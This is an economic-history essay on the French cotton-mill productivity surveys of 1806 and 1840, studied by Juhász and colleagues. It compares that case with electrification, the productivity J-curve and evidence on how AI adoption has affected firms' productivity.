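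Controlling for spindles per worker deals with part of this problem. With this control, productivity in the 2021 version still grew by 3.6% a year at the 10th percentile and 0.8% at the 90th, which implies that the gap between them narrowed by 95 log points, close to the main result of 99. The control captures the size of the machines and the number each worker handled, but not their speed. In Britain, higher output per spindle accounted for about half of the mule's gain since the 1790s, measured in logs. For French mills that did not report their spindles, the spindle counts are also estimates based partly on the type of machine.

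Total factor productivity also adjusts for spindles, but by that measure the gap narrowed by only 31 log points. The total factor productivity figures allow the relationship between revenue, workers and spindles to change between 1806 and 1840, while the control for spindles per worker assumes it was the same in both periods. The results are so far apart that it is hard to say how much of the narrowing came from the amount of machinery.

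Juhász and colleagues also argue that differences in machine quality probably mattered little, because regional suppliers built and maintained the machines and the productivity gap narrowed within regions too. But mills that shared a supplier could still have bought machines in different years. A switch to steam power is a less likely explanation, because two-thirds of French spinning mills still used water power in 1840 and, in the paper's 2021 version, mills with steam engines were slightly less productive than the rest.

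Metallurgy and paper milling offer a broader test, because both adopted new equipment without a similar narrowing. Metallurgy also had a comparable mix of old and new technology. In 1811 some French ironworks still used the Catalan forge, which made workable iron in one step, while others used the newer two-step process. A mix of old and new equipment is therefore not enough to produce the pattern in spinning.

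The comparison is less informative if spinning machines improved unusually fast. British inventors took out 489 patents for spinning between 1800 and 1847, compared with 243 for metallurgy and 122 for paper. Patents are a crude measure, and the spinning figure covers every fiber, but these counts give little reason to assume that machines improved equally fast in all three industries.

In their 2023 version, Juhász and colleagues call organizational challenges "the most promising candidate" and accept that other explanations are possible. In the abstract of the published article, they write more firmly that they "show" that trial and error in reorganizing production led to the low and uneven productivity. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Better organization probably contributed, given the historical accounts and the changes in mill buildings, but nobody has measured its effect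 separately from that of better machines.

Records of old mills that installed new machines would help separate the effects of machines and organization. If these mills caught up with new ones, their machines had been the main problem, but if they stayed behind, the problem was probably the building or the management. The 1806 survey recorded when each mill opened and which types of machine it used, but not when the owner bought them. Even with such records, the two effects would be hard to separate completely, because an owner whose building was too narrow for the larger mules might have had to keep the old ones.

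## What the case says about delayed gains from new technologies

Juhász and colleagues use the French mills to explain why productivity across an economy often rises only years after firms adopt a major technology.

### From badly run mills to late gains

The argument has five steps. The French evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the rest.

1. The new technology needs a new way of organizing production. This is clearly true of cotton spinning, which had to move from cottages to mills.
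2. Nobody yet knows the best way. In 1806 British owners were still experimenting and had no manual to consult, and the early French mill buildings with known dimensions varied widely.
3. Many adopters choose badly, and their productivity suffers. Productivity did differ greatly between mills, but Juhász and colleagues have no data on both the layout and the output of the same mill. They infer that bad choices caused the low productivity.
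4. Average productivity therefore starts below what the technology allows. This assumes that the weaker mills could have matched the best ones with the machines they had. Some had older machines, so it is only partly true.
5. The average rises as good practice spreads. The average did rise, mostly because the least productive mills disappeared, but better machines were spreading at the same time.

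In this argument, uneven productivity means a low average because a poor layout can only keep a mill below what its machines could produce. Suppose ten mills have identical machines that can produce 100 units per worker, but four of them have poor layouts and produce only 40. The average is 76. When well-planned mills replace those four, the average rises to 100, an increase of 32%, even though the machines have not improved.

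Juhász and colleagues point out that an observer who compared machine spinning with hand spinning around 1800 would have greatly underestimated the long-run gain. Average revenue per worker in the mills was 2.3 times as high in 1840 as in 1806. If hand spinners' productivity had stayed the same, the ratio of machine to hand productivity would have grown by the same factor.

### How much of the growth was catching up

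If the 90th percentile is taken as the frontier, catching up accounts for about 48 of the 82 log points of growth, or nearly three-fifths. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, and Juhász and colleagues do not report it themselves. Without catching up, average productivity would have risen by about 40% instead of 128%.

The 48 log points are best read as an upper limit on what weaker mills gained by adopting good organization, because some of the catching up came from better machines. The estimate also depends on how Juhász and colleagues value the yarn. When they use one price for all yarn in 1806, the 90th percentile rises by 54 log points. They do not report average growth under that pricing, but if it was still about 82 log points, catching up accounts for only 28 log points.

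The calculation could also miss some organizational learning. If the best mills of 1840 were better organized than those of 1806, that improvement would be part of the remaining 34 log points.

### The advantage of waiting

Juhász and colleagues also use the case to explain why firms are slow to adopt a new technology. A founder who builds early bears the losses from his own mistakes, while his competitors can see what worked and copy it. Juhász and colleagues call this a "strategic incentive to delay adoption" in their VoxEU summary.

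Whether waiting pays depends on how quickly others learn. Suppose a founder has a site for ten years, and a mill that opens now would earn 100 a year, or 1,000 in all. If he waits two years and can then copy a design that earns 130 a year, he makes 1,040 over the remaining eight years, slightly more than if he had built at once (ignoring interest). If the better design earns only 120, he makes 960 and should not have waited. Founders can't all gain this way, because if everyone waits, nobody finds the better design.

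French latecomers probably had an advantage, since the newer mills of 1806 were more productive and most of the early ones closed. But the survey covers only people who built a mill, so it cannot show that anyone delayed to gain this advantage. Half the mills had opened within about three years of the survey, so many founders were no longer waiting by then, if they ever had been. Cheap labor and a small market could also explain why France was slow to adopt the machines.

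### What the two surveys leave out

The French case supports the idea of a delay but does not show how long it lasted. The 34 years between 1806 and 1840 are only the interval between two surveys. Most of the catching up could have happened by 1815, or not until the 1830s, and the surveys would look the same.

Neither survey includes hand spinners, so Juhász and colleagues can measure productivity growth only after mills adopted the machines. They cannot measure how much productivity changed when spinning first moved to machines, or whether the worst early mills were any more productive than the cottages they replaced.

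The French pattern may well extend beyond cotton. Juhász and colleagues cite a review by the economist Chad Syverson, who reports larger productivity differences within industries where firms adopt information technology. They also cite evidence from modern American firms that rapid innovation brings a wave of new entrants, then a period of experimentation, then the exit of the unsuccessful ones. But the two best-known explanations of delayed gains, from electrification and from computing, involve a different mechanism from the replacement of failed mills.

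### Electrification: old factories that still worked

In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, cited in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) put electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

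David and Wright attribute much of the delay in gains from electrification to existing factories that still ran well enough on water or steam power. Owners had little reason to scrap them, so they often added electric motors to the equipment they had. Under this "group drive", one motor turned a shaft that drove several machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners no longer needed heavy overhead shafts or walls strong enough to hold them. They could build single-story factories, place machines in the order of the work, and rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

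Electrification, like mechanized cotton spinning, paid off fully only after owners had changed the layout of the factory. But American owners kept their old factories going because those still worked, whereas the French founders had no working mill to protect, and their new mills often failed. David and Wright found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Their data cover whole industries, so they cannot show whether the weakest factories improved most, as happened in French spinning.

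Electrification is also a poor guide to how long reorganization takes, because several other things changed at once. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that the productivity surge of the 1920s came from this combination, helped by high investment in new plants.

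### The J-curve: investment that statistics miss

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute the delay partly to measurement error. A firm that adopts a major technology has to train workers and design new procedures. These are investments, but they rarely appear in the accounts because they are intangible.

Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity as a remainder:

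productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from production to redesigning its procedures, and output falls from 100 to 90. Measured productivity falls too, because statisticians do not count the new procedures as output. If the new procedures later help the same 100 workers produce 115, statisticians credit the whole increase to productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling at first and then rising above its starting level.

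Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms' stock market values to estimate the missing investment. If a firm's value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as intangible investment. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that counting the intangibles that accompany computer hardware and software would raise the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

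The dip in the J-curve is partly a measurement error, because the firm is building something useful that isn't counted. The weak French mills really did produce little yarn per worker, and most closed without recovering. Under a J-curve, new adopters should also have had the lowest measured productivity while they were still training workers and setting up, but in 1806 the newest French mills were the most productive.

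### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve within individual firms. They used data on about 28,500 factories from a 2021 survey they worked on with the US Census Bureau, and followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The study covers AI from before the spread of chatbots, such as machine vision that checks products for defects and software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. About 23% of American factories used some AI in 2021.

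Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.3% less productive in 2021, after allowing for size, industry, equipment, management and other digital tools. In a comparison of each firm with itself in 2012 and 2017, the same difference in AI use went with a productivity loss of about 2%.

McElheran and colleagues also report a 44% loss in productivity, which needs much more caution. To get closer to cause and effect, they compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with factories whose managers did not. The second group used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI. If the two groups differed in productivity only because of AI, a full standard deviation more AI use would lower productivity by 44%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 65%. But a productivity difference of only 5% from any other cause would produce the whole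 estimate.

The AI study checked for other causes by looking at two groups of factories where expertise made no difference to AI use. In those groups, factories with and without the expertise showed no clear difference in productivity. This makes the result more credible but cannot rule out a small bias. Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the roughly 3% of factories whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. The losses of 1 to 2% are a better guide to the typical factory.

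Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker over the four years. These figures cover only surviving firms, so they probably overstate the gain.

Younger firms did better in both periods. The table shows what the published estimates imply for firms of different ages.

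| Age of firm | Productivity effect, 2012–17 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

On these estimates, AI use was associated with a productivity loss only in firms older than about 13 years. McElheran and colleagues argue that older firms had more to lose. Older factories that adopted AI gave up some management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance with shop-floor workers and sharing production targets widely. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older factories' loss to giving up these practices, though the calculation relies on the same comparison as the 44% figure.

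Factories that used AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. McElheran and colleagues therefore conclude that much of the early loss was real and came from reorganizing, not from measurement error.

The American evidence on reorganization is more direct than the French surveys, since it includes what managers changed. The problem was also different. Old American factories lost productivity by disrupting an organization that worked, while French founders had no earlier mill to disrupt. Newcomers did better in both cases. In America this was because they had fewer habits to give up. French newcomers probably did better because they had more examples to copy.

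### Generative AI so far

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity growth still appears small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The researchers expect larger gains as firms learn to use the technology better. Small gains now and larger ones later would fit a delay caused by reorganization. But they also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would keep the effect small even if reorganizing were easy.

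Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, offers evidence that a firm's earlier reorganization affects how readily it adopts AI. He used American job advertisements to compare firms that faced different pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic, depending on what employers competing for the same workers offered. A 10-percentage-point increase in a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021–22 raised the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. The effect was 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm.

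Schubert's explanation is that remote work led firms to hire more technical and managerial staff and to invest in cloud systems and data, all of which they could reuse for AI. French mill founders had much less to build on, because experience with home spinning was of little use in a factory. If Schubert is right, some firms will adapt to AI much faster than others. But a job advertisement that mentions AI shows that a firm wants AI skills, not that it has become more productive.

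### Whether AI will follow the cotton mills

AI should be easier to introduce than a spinning mule because a firm can start using it without a new building. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give the example of a software company that uses AI to answer customers' questions. The company already has customers, incoming questions and a standard for a good answer, so it can save time once the system is connected and reliable. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, expect new products to take longer because a founder still has to find customers and win approvals.

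Mistakes should also be easier to correct with AI. A French owner whose mill was too narrow for a pair of mules could do little about it, while a firm that has given AI the wrong task can try another arrangement within weeks. Failed experiments should therefore lead to closure less often.

Good methods may also spread faster. McElheran and colleagues estimate that when other factories in the same firm used AI, a factory's revenue per worker, after the cost of materials, rose by as much as 40%. The size of this gain is doubtful for the same reason as the 44% loss, and a head office can pass on methods that a competitor would never see. Still, the estimate suggests that some know-how can spread without anyone moving to bring it, as the English engineers at Toulouse did.

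The argument for a slow transition is that software leaves parts of a firm unchanged. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that somebody has to check AI's work wherever a mistake would be serious, which takes time and expertise. He cites a study of customer support, where AI raised productivity by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers became 19% slower when using AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date, so the second figure is a poor guide to current AI. Frey is more convincing on the broader point that courts, insurers and regulators have to accept new ways of checking work, and that they change more slowly than the models do.

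Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports similar problems inside companies. Executives told her that individual workers were getting more done but their companies as a whole saw little benefit, because they had not redesigned the work around those workers. Some banks were holding back because they feared liability if an AI agent bought something a customer did not want. These are anecdotes, some from consultants who sell help with such changes, but they describe the kind of obstacle Frey has in mind.

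Approval rules could in one respect be harder to change than a floor plan, because a bank cannot decide alone who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes, whereas a mill founder could choose the layout of his next building himself. AI is also changing faster than mill machinery did. British mill layouts settled only once the machinery had become standard, and AI is still far from standardized. A firm that works out how to check one model's output may have to start again when a more capable model can do the whole job.

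A closer test of the analogy would compare firms that use the same AI for the same work. If these firms are repeating the experience of the French mills, their productivity should differ widely at first, and the gap should then close mainly because the worst arrangements disappear. McElheran and colleagues' results by age come closest to such a test, but they are average effects and don't show how the distribution of productivity among AI users changed.
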